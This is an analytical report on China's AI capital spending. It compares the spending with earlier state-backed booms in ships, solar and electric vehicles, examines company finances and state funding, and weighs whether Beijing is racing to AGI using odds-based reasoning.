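The ratings in the table show how well the first years of spending would have predicted each outcome. They are judgements, and another analyst might rate some outcomes one step higher or lower.

| Boom | Central priority | Amount later produced | Purpose of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships, 2006–08 | Well: the spending followed a published national plan | Well: China soon became the largest builder | Poorly: cheaper trade and naval strength are both still plausible |
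| Solar, 2001–08 | Partly: local governments moved first and the centre followed | Well: China came to dominate every stage of production | Poorly: factories built for European customers later supplied China's own grid |
| Electric vehicles, 2009–15 | Well: the centre designed and helped fund the subsidies | Fairly well: output grew hugely, but fraud inflated the early figures | Partly: cars did replace petrol ones, but early spending gave little sign of a large export industry |

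Early spending predicted the state's priorities and the industries' output better than it predicted the state's purpose. Priorities are the easiest to predict because Beijing publishes its plans and local officials follow them. Output is predictable because factories are built to produce, and their owners will often accept very low prices before closing them.

The state's purpose for an industry can change after the factories are built. In 2001, Wuxi's officials wanted a successful local exporter. A decade later, the central government used the solar industry to expand the domestic power supply, and CKGSB Knowledge now argues that cheap solar power could help China's AI industry. Nobody could have inferred these later uses from Suntech's accounts.

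The quantity column makes spending look more reliable than it is, because all three industries are famous for their growth. A fair test would also include industries that received early support but achieved little. The chip projects in Wuhan and Nanjing show that large announced sums can produce nothing, and predictions based on all of China's promoted industries would be right less often. This problem affects the purpose column less, since spending was a poor indicator of purpose even in successful industries.

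### Whether the waste was necessary

Defenders of China's approach accept that it wastes money. In their view, the central government names an industry, many cities try to enter it, competition eliminates most of the companies, and the survivors are good enough to lead the world. They see the failures as unavoidable because officials can't know in advance which companies will survive.

The best evidence for this comes from solar. *Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2026) compares cities that subsidised solar with similar cities that did not, between 2004 and 2020. It estimates that the benefits to Chinese citizens exceeded the cost of the subsidies by 65%, and by about twice as much when environmental benefits are included. Local subsidies explain 40–50% of the national changes in solar innovation, prices and revenue. Companies learned to make panels at lower cost as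 they produced more, which then helped everyone who bought them.

The shipbuilding study found the opposite, but the two studies measure different things. The 18% return on ship subsidies counts only shipbuilders' profits, while the solar estimate counts benefits to citizens more broadly. Including Chinese shipowners' gains raises the shipbuilding return only to 24%, because foreigners bought most of the ships. More importantly, shipbuilding was a mature technology with little left to learn, whereas solar panels were improving quickly.

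Even where the method worked, much of the waste was probably avoidable. Barwick and colleagues find that more than two thirds of the shipbuilding support went to new entrants, where it did the least good, and that governments gave out 90% of the support during the boom of 2006–08. In their simulations, production and investment subsidies returned 38% when paid in the boom and 70% when the same amount was paid in the slump, when yards had spare capacity and fewer weak companies entered. In solar, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues find that all kinds of subsidy paid off but that innovation subsidies were the most cost-effective, so cities could have made more progress for the same money. The solar estimates stop in 2020, before the present losses.

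The central government's behaviour suggests it didn't regard the waste as necessary. It restricted new shipyards, favoured efficient solar panels and made bus companies prove that their vehicles were on the road. In each case it narrowed its support after the glut or fraud appeared, but kept supporting the industry. Beijing has treated computing in much the same way since 2024, and the earlier booms suggest that such restraint is compatible with wanting the industry to grow.

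### Where the comparison with AI fails

A half-empty AI data centre will be harder to rescue by waiting for demand than a half-empty solar factory was in 2011, because its chips lose value sooner. If AI chips lose their value evenly over five years and a shipyard's dock does so over 25, three idle years remove 60% of the chips' value and 12% of the dock's. The difference from earlier booms may be smaller than this, since solar equipment also goes out of date quickly and old AI chips can still do undemanding work. But few chips will stay competitive for the six to eight years that the largest Chinese clusters need to pay for themselves.

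This matters less where tenants bring their own chips, as they seem to in Ulanqab. Unlike a hall that a local state company has already filled with weak chips, an empty hall with a good electricity supply can stay useful until customers arrive, much as an idle dock can.

Exports are also less likely to absorb the surplus in computing power. Unsold solar panels can be stored and exported later, but unused computing time can't. Chinese labs can export computing power by selling foreign customers access to their models, but this requires chips that run the models well and customers willing to have their data processed in China. The data centres with the most idle machines tend to have chips unsuited to this work.

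The biggest difference between solar and AI is in what companies can buy. Early solar companies bought complete production lines from Germany, Italy and the United States, with much of the technology built into the machines, so they could turn a loan from a city into a working factory quite quickly. A Chinese AI company with the same loan can't freely buy the best chips, because the United States restricts their export. The 2012 solar plan called for 80% of production equipment to be Chinese by 2015, much as the draft plan for AI data centres calls for 80% Chinese technology. Solar companies could keep importing while their domestic suppliers caught up. AI companies are much less able to do this, so a forecast of China's computing power based on its spending is likely to be less accurate than a similar forecast for solar panels would have been.

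The purpose of AI investment will also be harder to infer. A solar panel can only generate electricity, and a bulk carrier has limited uses, but the same AI chip can help train a frontier model this year, run a shopping chatbot the next and then process a city's camera footage, without its owner buying any new hardware.

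## Separate company motives from state goals in AI capital spending

An AI chip can do many jobs, so its owner's business is a better clue to its purpose than the chip itself. Private companies buy most of the AI chips in China. Their accounts, loans and chip orders help show how much of the spending has a commercial explanation and which of their choices Beijing has changed.

### What the 932 billion yuan covers

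In its September report, Rhodium Group forecasts that AI capital spending will rise 103% in 2026, to 932 billion yuan, and exceed 1.2 trillion yuan in 2027. The 2027 figure is rounded down considerably, since Rhodium also forecasts 39% growth and a total of $193 billion for that year, both of which imply almost 1.3 trillion yuan.

Rhodium attributes the 932 billion to 13 listed companies, which can't be quite right. Huawei, one of the 13, isn't listed. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is also unlisted and isn't among the 13, yet Rhodium calls its enlarged spending plan the biggest contributor to this year's growth. Most likely, the 13 are the companies whose finances Rhodium examined, while the total comes from the spending plans of the big platforms and telecom companies, including ByteDance.

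How much ByteDance adds is uncertain because its plan kept growing. Late in 2025 the company was considering 160 billion yuan for 2026. By May the plan had passed 200 billion, partly because memory chips had become more expensive (Feng, 2026, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*). In September, *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？* (丁, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that ByteDance was discussing up to $70 billion (about 470 billion yuan). All these figures come from unnamed sources.

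Private platforms account for most of Rhodium's total, even on a cautious estimate. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent 208 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. If they spend the same again in the second half and ByteDance spends only 200 billion yuan over the year, the four will reach 616 billion, about two thirds of the total. If ByteDance spends $70 billion, their share would be 95%. That would leave too little for Huawei and the telecom companies, so Rhodium probably assumed a ByteDance figure between the two. These calculations count all of the four companies' capex as AI spending, which overstates their share somewhat.

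Rhodium puts China's AI spending at 15–20% of the American level. The spending gap is wider than the gap in data-centre capacity, because construction costs less in China and Chinese companies can't buy many of the most expensive chips. Everlyn and colleagues count more than 24 GW of data centres of all kinds in China and 56 GW in the United States, so China has about 43% as much capacity.

Spending also rises and falls with the supply of chips. Tencent's capex declined during 2025 because it had trouble getting AI chips, and supply has since improved. The decline and later recovery in its capex therefore don't show that its ambitions in AI changed. The surge in spending is also recent. Capex at Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu rose 105% in the second quarter of 2026, but Chinese cloud companies' capex over the past four quarters was only 30% higher than in the four before. Both figures are from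 the bank Jefferies, as given in an AI-written summary, 金融界's *中国云厂商资本开支转向智能算力* (2026).

Rhodium's forecast for 2027 now looks optimistic. In November the US government restricted Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. People familiar with the cloud companies' plans now expect the companies' AI investment to slow, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026).

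### Whose intent each spender can reveal

| Spender | How it expects to earn the money back | Exposure to state direction | A current figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Renting out computing power | Needs land, electricity and permission to import chips | Capex of 67.7bn yuan in the June quarter |
| Tencent | Better-aimed advertising, cloud services | As for Alibaba | Capex of 52.8bn yuan in the June quarter |
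| ByteDance | Advertising, online shopping, cloud services | As for Alibaba | Over 200bn yuan planned for 2026 as of May |
| Baidu | Search, cloud services, AI applications | As for Alibaba | Capex of 11.4bn yuan in the June quarter |
| State telecom companies | Renting out computing power and network capacity | The centre appoints their leaders | China Mobile put 15.6bn yuan into its computing network in half a year |
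| Huawei | Selling AI chips and cloud services | Gains when officials favour Chinese chips | Tencent may move 15bn yuan or more to Huawei and other Chinese suppliers in 2027 |
| AI labs | Subscriptions and paid access to models | Varies with their customers and investors | Four labs raised 179bn yuan in eight months |
| Data-centre operators | Rent, mostly from platforms | Need land, electricity and approval | 54.3% of new computing projects involve finance leases |

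The June-quarter figures come from company accounts, as reported by Caixin Global (2026) in an article on a forecast by the rating agency Moody's. Alibaba's investment had already risen to 126 billion yuan in the year to March, up from 86 billion, according to BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland.

Alibaba's spending has the plainest commercial explanation, because the company gives its Qwen models away and earns money when customers rent its machines to run them. Tencent's return is harder to see because it is part of advertising revenue. Huxiu (虎嗅) reports that this revenue grew 22% in the second quarter, to 43.6 billion yuan, and that Tencent credited AI. ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, has more than 200 million daily users but brings in less than 1 million yuan a day, while advertising on Douyin brings in an estimated 1 billion yuan or more a day. If AI makes Douyin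 slightly better at selling things, ByteDance can earn more than it spends on AI even if Doubao never makes a profit.

These companies can't ignore Beijing, but their shareholders pay for the chips. Their spending therefore shows very little about what the leadership would sacrifice.

Spending by the state telecom companies is better evidence of state goals, because the state owns most of each company and loses money if the computing is unprofitable. But the sums are modest. Doubling China Mobile's half-year figure gives about 31 billion yuan, or about 3% of Rhodium's total. The companies also make money on AI data centres overall, so they would have a reason to build some under any government.

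Huawei is the hardest company to classify. It is private, but its chips sell better when Beijing discourages foreign ones, so commercial interest and state policy would explain an expansion of its chip business equally well.

The AI lab Zhipu (also called Z.AI) depends heavily on government and company customers. Moonshot AI has earned more than half of its revenue abroad since late 2025, and MiniMax earned 61% of its revenue abroad in the first half of 2026. Foreign customers can choose American models instead, so Moonshot and MiniMax have a commercial reason to stay close to the frontier whether or not Beijing wants them to.

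Data-centre operators mostly expand to meet their tenants' demand. One of the largest, GDS, had customers for 91.9% of its working space in 2024 and for 64.1% of the space it was still building, according to S&P Global (2025). Everlyn and colleagues find that a single platform leases a fifth of the country's capacity. When an operator builds a hall for ByteDance and ByteDance fills it with chips, an analyst should count one decision to expand, even though two companies report capex.

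### Who bears the cost

Late in 2025, China's big cloud companies could still pay for AI out of their earnings. Capex took about half of their operating cash flow in the third quarter, compared with 71% for their American counterparts, according to UBS figures in Yicai Global's *China’s Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check, Making Bubble Unlikely*. By the June quarter of 2026, Alibaba's capex was about three times its operating cash flow. Its free cash flow, the cash left after capex, was minus 44.7 billion yuan, according to InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти залучають понад $50 млрд на розвиток ШІ* (2026), which draws on the Chinese outlet 钛媒体.

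The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. It would have been about 35 billion if Tencent had not paid about 51 billion yuan in advance for AI in the second quarter, mainly to reserve computing power. That payment didn't count as capex, so an analyst who looks only at Tencent's capex misses about half of what the company paid out for AI infrastructure that quarter.

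ByteDance is under milder pressure. Its profit for the first half of 2026 slipped to $20 billion even though revenue grew by around 30%, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. It then took out a three-year loan of $29.6 billion, which it can extend to five years, according to 财新网's *字节跳动获得296亿美元贷款* (2026).

The terms of that loan are useful evidence. ByteDance had asked for about $20 billion, but banks offered more than $30 billion. According to 丁, the interest rate starts at 0.68 percentage points above a benchmark dollar rate, down from 0.85 on the company's earlier foreign loans. The American banks Citigroup and JPMorgan coordinated the deal, and they have no reason to subsidise Beijing's AI goals. Chinese state banks may well be among the nearly 30 lenders, but they would be lending on terms that foreign banks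 also accepted.

Alibaba raised HK$80 billion ($10.2 billion) in August by selling new shares. It plans to spend about 60% on computing infrastructure around the world and the rest mainly on large AI data centres and cloud upgrades. Tencent has been considering issuing up to $5 billion in bonds. As 钛媒体 points out, none of the three companies looks short of money on paper, so they seem to be raising money to build faster than their cash flow allows.

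Chinese platforms rely on bonds much less than American ones do. Banks ask for less disclosure than bond investors and like data centres as collateral. Loans are also cheap, with a median rate of 2.8% on Tencent's long-term yuan loans in 2025, while America's five big cloud companies paid an average of about 4.4% on their long-term bonds. That difference can't simply be attributed to state banks, because Tencent and Baidu also borrowed cheaply outside the banks, paying only about 2.6% on their long-term yuan bonds.

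The labs have little collateral and depend on selling shares. Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek raised 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January, and investors in Moonshot are betting on what its shares will fetch if it lists too. That makes the labs vulnerable to a fall in the stock market. Shanghai's STAR 50 index of technology shares dropped 43% between late July and late November, according to *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026).

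### Spending far more than the models earn

China's AI models bring in about $10.7 billion a year, less than 8% of the $139 billion that Rhodium expects companies to spend on AI capex in 2026. ByteDance earns about $4 billion of this, Alibaba $2.4 billion, Moonshot $1 billion, MiniMax $0.8 billion and DeepSeek $0.5 billion.

Judging by the American figures, companies would probably accept such a return even without the state's encouragement. OpenAI and Anthropic together have annual revenue of about $105 billion on the same measure, which is 13% of the roughly $800 billion that American companies are spending on data centres this year. Including Google's models and others would raise the percentage. The Chinese ratio is worse, but American companies, which the Communist Party doesn't control, are also spending many times what their models earn.

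Model revenue also leaves out much of what the platforms gain. Tencent's advertising revenue in the second quarter was about 7.9 billion yuan higher than a year earlier. If AI caused the whole increase and the increase lasted a year, it would be worth about $4.7 billion, or 44% of the revenue of all Chinese models combined. AI surely didn't cause all of it, but even 25% of that amount would exceed what Moonshot earns.

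The commercial case for AI spending is still weaker in China than in the United States. Alibaba's cloud business had an adjusted profit margin of 10% in the first half of 2026, compared with 39% for Amazon's and 34% for Google's. Zhipu's gross margin fell from 41% to 26% and MiniMax's from 25% to 18%. Companies that invest under these conditions may be making a mistake, or may fear losing existing customers to a rival with better AI, and neither explanation would be evidence of the leadership's goals.

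### What a state-backed frontier programme would look like

To underwrite a frontier programme, the state would have to promise to cover the cost of building the most capable models, even if the effort failed. Such a promise should be visible in the labs' finances.

| If the state were underwriting frontier AI | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| State money would go to the labs at least as readily as to chipmakers | It went mainly to chips and servers |
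| Leading labs could train the largest models without earning the cost back | DeepSeek's founder says it can't afford to |
| Labs could keep raising money when share prices fell | They depend on the stock market, and the fall is too recent to judge |
| Labs would get the best available chips, imported ones included | In May Beijing had still not allowed imports of Nvidia's H200 |
| Lenders to failed computing companies would recover their money | 15 leasing companies suffered losses when one company in Sichuan went bankrupt |

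The first row has the most reliable figures. Since 2023, government guidance funds and state investment platforms have supplied 47% of the equity investment in AI chips and servers, and banks, most of them state-owned, have supplied another 14%. Governments directly provided about 30% in AI cloud computing. Private money dominates in models and applications, which fits Rhodium's expectation that the state will keep favouring chips over labs.

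This division doesn't prove that the leadership cares little about frontier models. 虎嗅 points out that chips and servers can serve as collateral and appear in official statistics, while most of a lab's value lies in the knowledge of a few hundred researchers. An official who has to account for state assets will prefer the servers, whatever the leadership thinks of the labs. Many of the guidance funds are also local, so their choices partly reflect what city governments want.

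Stan quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." This remark also needs some discounting, because the company has been raising money and had a reason to sound poor. But it is consistent with *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models* (Yap, 2026), which puts the funds available to Chinese AI companies at a tenth of those available in the United States.

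DeepSeek's fundraising is the best reason to doubt that the state will stay out of the labs. A Caixin cover story republished by Global Neighbours lists state-backed funds, the National Council for Social Security Fund and state capital from DeepSeek's home city, Hangzhou, among the possible investors. Several market participants told Caixin that foreigners could not take part. But the social security fund invests to help pay future pensions, and it may simply see DeepSeek, then valued at about 300 billion yuan, as a good investment. State investment would be much stronger evidence of a frontier programme if the state shareholders accepted years of losses, or put in more money after private investors had refused.

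The published accounts can't rule out a secret programme. They do make it unlikely that the 932 billion yuan is one.

### Moving budgets to Chinese chips

Chinese companies are buying chips they would not choose on performance alone. In May Feng reported that ByteDance had set aside a larger share of its budget for Chinese AI chips, to reduce geopolitical risk and to heed Beijing's call to buy them. In December AsiaOne reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives. The pressure to switch came from different governments in the two cases.

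In May the US government had approved exports of the H200 to China but Beijing had not yet let companies import it, so Beijing was the immediate obstacle, at least for that chip. It seems to have allowed imports later, since Rhodium expected shipments from August. The policy is stricter for data centres with state support, which have to use only Chinese chips.

By December the US government was the main obstacle. Its November rule threatened the companies' access to Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, mostly in South-East Asia, where Chinese developers had been renting computing power to train their best models. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and may now move up to half of that budget to Chinese suppliers. If it loses access to Nvidia, it will move most of the rest too. The companies haven't decided how much to move because they are waiting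 to see how strictly the United States enforces the rule. If they were acting mainly on Beijing's request, American enforcement would matter much less to them.

A purely commercial company might also buy some Chinese chips as insurance. Suppose a year's work costs 100 million yuan on Nvidia chips and 130 million on Chinese ones, and there is a one in four chance that the Nvidia supply will be cut off, which would cost the company 200 million yuan in lost business. Relying on Nvidia then carries an expected loss of 50 million yuan, so paying 30 million extra for Chinese chips is sensible even without a government request. If the chance of a cut-off were only one in 20, the expected loss would be 10 million, and the company would need another reason, such as political pressure, to pay the extra 30 million.

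Outsiders don't know how the companies rate that risk, so they can't say how much of the May shift was obedience. The December shift can be explained almost entirely without obedience. The companies also have an ordinary business motive for it, because each plans to spend on chipmakers it owns or backs. Alibaba will spend more on its in-house chip unit, T-Head, and ByteDance on its own designs, while Tencent may favour Enflame, in which it has invested.

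Much of the new budget may go unspent because Chinese factories can't make enough advanced chips and the American rules make it harder for Chinese designers to use factories run by TSMC and Samsung. One source expects Tencent's total spending to fall in 2027, and Alibaba's chief executive has said the company may lower its long-term target of 20 GW of data-centre capacity. If these cuts happen, they will be evidence of a chip shortage, not of declining interest in AI among the companies or the leadership.

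### Whether private spending is state strategy by other means

Some analysts think the distinction between company and state is misleading in China. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* argues that the people who run government financing, and the terms they attach to it, now have disproportionate influence over what gets built. Cheng, a scholar whose views appear in China Banking News' *Why China believes it will win the global AI race*, makes a similar point and approves of the state's role. He thinks AI needs more patient capital than the market will supply, and that policy banks and guidance funds can provide it.

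Another argument is that Beijing can pursue a strategy by persuading companies to pay for it. The NDRC expects companies to do most of the investing in the national computing network. Officials control land, electricity and chip imports, so a platform that ignored national priorities would be taking a serious risk. On this view, the leadership is getting hundreds of billions of yuan of AI infrastructure at the expense of the platforms' shareholders.

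The argument is strongest for chipmakers, which get much of their capital from the state, and weaker for the platforms, which account for most of the spending and fund it with their own earnings, new shares and loans. ChinaTalk counts 7.7 trillion yuan committed to guidance funds over two decades, but money committed to a fund is not necessarily invested in AI. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* reports that bank lending to technology companies is growing fast. But the 3.27 trillion yuan it cites was lent to small and medium-sized companies in every field of technology, which excludes companies as large as ByteDance.

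The size of the platforms' spending does not support the argument either. American companies in the same businesses spend five or six times as much, so advertising, cloud services and the fear of falling behind are enough to produce capex on this scale without any instruction from Beijing. Beijing may still have encouraged some of the spending, and could probably have stopped much of it, so the total suggests that the leadership is content to see the platforms build.

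The state's influence is easier to detect in what the platforms buy. Beijing again put self-sufficiency in chips ahead of having the best models when it held back the H200 in May. It relented within months, which suggests there were limits to what it would sacrifice for self-sufficiency.

The American rule now sets up a more direct test. Zhipu has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot has warned that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. There are too few Chinese chips to meet demand. If officials reserve them for the labs and make platforms or state telecom companies wait, they will be giving up something they want for the sake of frontier AI. If the chips go to the highest bidder, the platforms will probably get them.

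## Weigh the rival explanations of China's AI spending

When chips are scarce, giving them to one user means refusing another, so their allocation may say more about Beijing's goals than the 932 billion yuan that Rhodium Group expects companies to spend. To use such a clue, an analyst has to know which explanations it could tell apart. Three are in circulation:

- The leadership is directing a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, and would sacrifice other goals to get there.
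- The leadership wants self-reliance and wide use: chips that no foreign government can cut off, and AI in as many factories, hospitals and offices as possible.
- The spending mostly adds up local and commercial aims, so the total says little about the leadership.

All three explanations can be partly true. Chinese-made chips would help with a later race to AGI, and a leadership with either goal might willingly let the platforms pay. Local and commercial aims explain who is spending rather than what Beijing wants. Analysts can tell the explanations apart mainly where one goal gets in the way of another.

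| | Race to AGI | Self-reliance and wide use | Local and commercial aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce Chinese chips | Officials reserve them for one or two labs | Officials spread them among many users | They go to whoever pays most or ordered first |
| Foreign chips | Officials let in as many as possible | Officials limit them to protect Chinese chipmakers | Companies buy all that both governments allow |
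| Central money | Mostly to labs | Mostly to chipmakers and to industries adopting AI | Very little; cities and companies pay |
| Heavy losses | The centre keeps labs going | The centre keeps chipmakers going | Owners cut back |
| The best models | Officials restrict access to them | Companies share them widely | Companies do whatever sells |

The table has no row for total spending because all three explanations predict a lot of it.

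### How far one observation should move an estimate

Odds compare the probability of one explanation with that of its rival. An analyst who gives a race to AGI a 20% chance and self-reliance an 80% chance has odds of 1 to 4. New evidence changes the odds by a simple rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds before the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds after it. The rule applies only to explanations that exclude each other, so suppose the analyst asks which of these two goals the leadership would put first if it had to choose. The probabilities below are invented.

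| Observation | Probability if Beijing is racing | Probability if it wants self-reliance | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a race afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A city builds an AI data centre | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 22% |
| The centre gives its scarcest chips to one lab | 50% | 5% | 10 | 71% |

The data centre raises the odds from 1:4 to 1.125:4, a probability of about 22%. The chips raise them to 10:4, or about 71%.

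If China's leaders are racing, they are more likely to have cities building data centres (90%) than to give their scarcest chips to a single lab (50%). Giving the chips to one lab is still much better evidence of racing, because leaders with other priorities would hardly ever do it. Analysts need to ask how likely a fact would be if China weren't racing, but they often stop after showing that it is likely if China is.

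### A hundred cities and one signal

An analyst who sees 100 cities building might apply the ratio of 1.125 a hundred times. That would multiply the odds that Beijing is racing to AGI by about 130,000, turning a 20% suspicion into near certainty.

The multiplication would be valid only if the cities made their decisions independently of one another, given what the leadership wants, and cities responding to the same State Council document do not. Suppose the centre signals support for computing with a probability of 90% if it is racing and 80% if it wants self-reliance. Suppose also that all 100 cities build if they get the signal and none do otherwise. The probability of seeing 100 data centres is then the same as the probability of the signal, so the ratio is still 1.125 and the probability of a race is still 22%. The analyst learns from the first data centre that the signal went out, and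 learns nothing more from the other 99.

Cities that would have built without any signal don't help either, because their decisions don't depend on what the leadership wants. The number of cities may be weak evidence of how strong the signal was, if a racing leadership would offer officials bigger rewards, but it counts as only one extra observation rather than 99.

The same mistake is easy to make with documents. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, the fullest case for AGI as a central goal, cites an AGI programme in the city of Beijing, competitions in Inner Mongolia and Anhui, and another programme in Shanghai. All four date from May 2023 or later, after the Politburo called for the development of AGI that spring, so they may all be responses to the same statement. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence is better evidence,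 because the city and the science ministry backed its founding in 2020, well before the Politburo's statement.

### What the Believer and the Skeptic count

In early 2025 ChinaTalk staged a debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic. Both cite spending figures, but most of those figures can't settle the argument.

The Believer points to the $47 billion third phase of the Big Fund, Bank of China's promise of 1 trillion yuan over five years, and Alibaba's plan to spend 380 billion yuan over three. The Skeptic replies that a leadership that wanted chips for economic or military reasons would also have enlarged the Big Fund. The bank's promise covers robots, new materials and the low-altitude economy as well as AI models. Alibaba's plan averages 127 billion yuan a year, and the company did invest 126 billion in the year to March 2026. But a company that rents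 out computing power would also spend this much if it expected more customers.

The Skeptic's comparisons with the United States are no better, since inferring weak intent from low spending is the Believer's error in reverse. Alibaba's plan came to $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon spent $77.8 billion in 2024. We would expect that gap if China didn't care about AGI, but also if it cared a great deal and couldn't buy the chips or raise the capital.

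The Skeptic has a stronger argument about how China used the chips it had. By one estimate the country added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but nobody with the power to pool them did so, and they ended up in small and often underused centres. When the industry ministry invited AGI projects, it listed them with the metaverse and brain–computer interfaces, and the data centres they described had just 1,024 chips each.

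ChinaTalk judged the Skeptic's case stronger, but said that a radical centralisation of resources, together with a new tone in public statements, could signal a change. Planners designed the national computing network to let customers anywhere rent machines, so although it may look like centralisation, it is close to the opposite of reserving machines for one lab.

Recent funding has weakened the Skeptic's point about money. In early 2025, no major Chinese AI start-up was worth more than $3.3 billion, leaving aside DeepSeek, which had no outside investors. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reports that DeepSeek raised more than $7 billion in June 2026. It raised nearly $16 billion more in October, from investors that included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*.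 Company records cited in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* list China Mobile and China Telecom among DeepSeek's investors.

This is the best new evidence for the Believer, since state money had mostly gone to chips and servers, but it isn't strong. The state companies invested alongside Tencent, the battery maker CATL and several venture capital firms, so DeepSeek evidently looked like a good investment to people with no duty to serve national strategy. Telecom companies that rent out computing power also have an ordinary reason to want a stake in a large potential customer.

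### Several races, or none

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thinks it is a mistake to ask about a single AI race. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes competition to make AI more efficient, get people to adopt it, and build it into cars, phones and robots. Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that will improve many industries and are not aiming for AGI.

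Much of the evidence for this account concerns companies, and it is less useful for telling the explanations apart than it seems. A lab desperate to reach AGI but short of chips would also work hard on efficiency, and Chan agrees that necessity is a large part of why labs do so. Giving models away wins users, which suits a commercial strategy as well as a national one.

Chan's evidence on chips is much better. It includes Beijing's limits on H200 imports and the high cost of making advanced chips at home. Chinese factories can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, so they make leading-edge chips by passing each wafer through older machines several times. This ruins more chips and raises the cost of the rest, but the factories plan to expand production about fivefold within a year or two. Chan compares the chip programme to the Manhattan Project. If the leadership is making wartime-style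 sacrifices for anything in AI, it seems to be for chips.

Others go further and reject the idea of a race. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* calls the race a powerful but misleading narrative. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American companies used that narrative to win contracts and fend off regulation. That is a good reason to distrust the companies, but the claim that there is a race could still be true. The article's direct evidence against a race is that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power and that the State Council's "AI Plus" guideline never mentions AGI.

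The Jamestown Foundation cites the same guideline as proof that AGI has become a national goal. The two disagree because Jamestown counts targets for AI agents and large models as steps towards AGI. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, adds to the confusion, since it can also mean "general-purpose AI". A few months after the Politburo used the term in 2023, the party's main newspaper explained it as AI that can do more than one kind of task.

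That explanation no longer fits the national five-year plan of March 2026. Qian notes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the plan lists AGI separately from general-purpose models. But the drafters wrote only that China should "explore" paths to AGI, while they called for "extraordinary measures" on semiconductors. They could have used the stronger wording for both, so their choice is more informative than the number of times the plan mentions AI. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) puts that number at 52, five times as many as in the previous plan.

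Those who think China isn't racing also sometimes cite spending as evidence. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* contrasts America's enormous investment in frontier AI with narrower Chinese investments in manufacturing and consumer services. It also says that 80% of the competition for government support in China happens at the local level. If so, the narrow focus may reflect what thousands of local officials and companies found useful, which makes it weak evidence of the leadership's intent.

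### When company leaders talk about AGI

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said, "Our destination is AGI." *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that he repeatedly told investors so in May 2026. Founders who are raising money tend to sound ambitious, but Liang invested enough of his own money to keep control of the company, so his statements are fairly good evidence of what he wants.

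Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has also called AGI his company's ultimate goal. He argued on commercial grounds that because wages make up half of the world economy, machines that could do most human work would create the largest industry on earth.

Neither Wu nor Baidu's chief executive speaks for China's leadership. The Jamestown Foundation treats Wu's later claim that AGI is a certainty as a sign that the party-state considers it attainable. By that reasoning, the Baidu executive's remark that today's best AI is far from AGI would be a sign that the party-state has doubts.

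DeepSeek's plans for its chips are also less clear-cut than Liang's words. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a cluster larger than any the Skeptic could find in China in 2025. But DeepSeek intends to use the chips to answer users' questions and currently has no plans to train models on them. The plan is the company's own, and its timing depends on how many chips Huawei can make. It is not the example of the central government giving its scarcest chips to one lab, though it could come close if officials told Huawei to supply DeepSeek first.

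Arguments over spending rarely change anyone's position, and the odds rule shows why. A Believer who starts at 50% and sees evidence with a ratio of 1.125 moves to 53%, while a Skeptic who starts at 20% moves to 22%. They could exchange capex figures for years and stay about as far apart. A single observation with a ratio of 10 would move them to 91% and 71%, and both would then think a race more likely than not.

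### Which evidence separates the explanations best

Each ratio in this table is a rough guess at how much more likely the most telling observation of that kind would be if China were racing than if it were seeking self-reliance. The order of the ratios matters more than their exact values.

| Evidence | Ratio | What observers knew by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation of scarce chips | 10 | Beijing held up a huge shipment of Nvidia chips; DeepSeek was waiting for Chinese ones |
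| Central budgets | 5 | Most state money went to chips, but some reached DeepSeek |
| Projects kept despite losses | 3 | Beijing stood by chipmaking; there was no known rescue of a lab |
| Internal directives | 2 | Data centres with state support had to use Chinese chips |
| Public plans | 1.5 | "Extraordinary measures" for chips, "explore" for AGI |
| Total capex | 1.1 | Spending was on course to double in 2026 |

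**Scarce chips** come first because neither companies nor governments can simply buy more. *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites a Reuters report from early November that Beijing had withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. So Beijing seems to have relented less than Rhodium Group's forecast of shipments from August implied.

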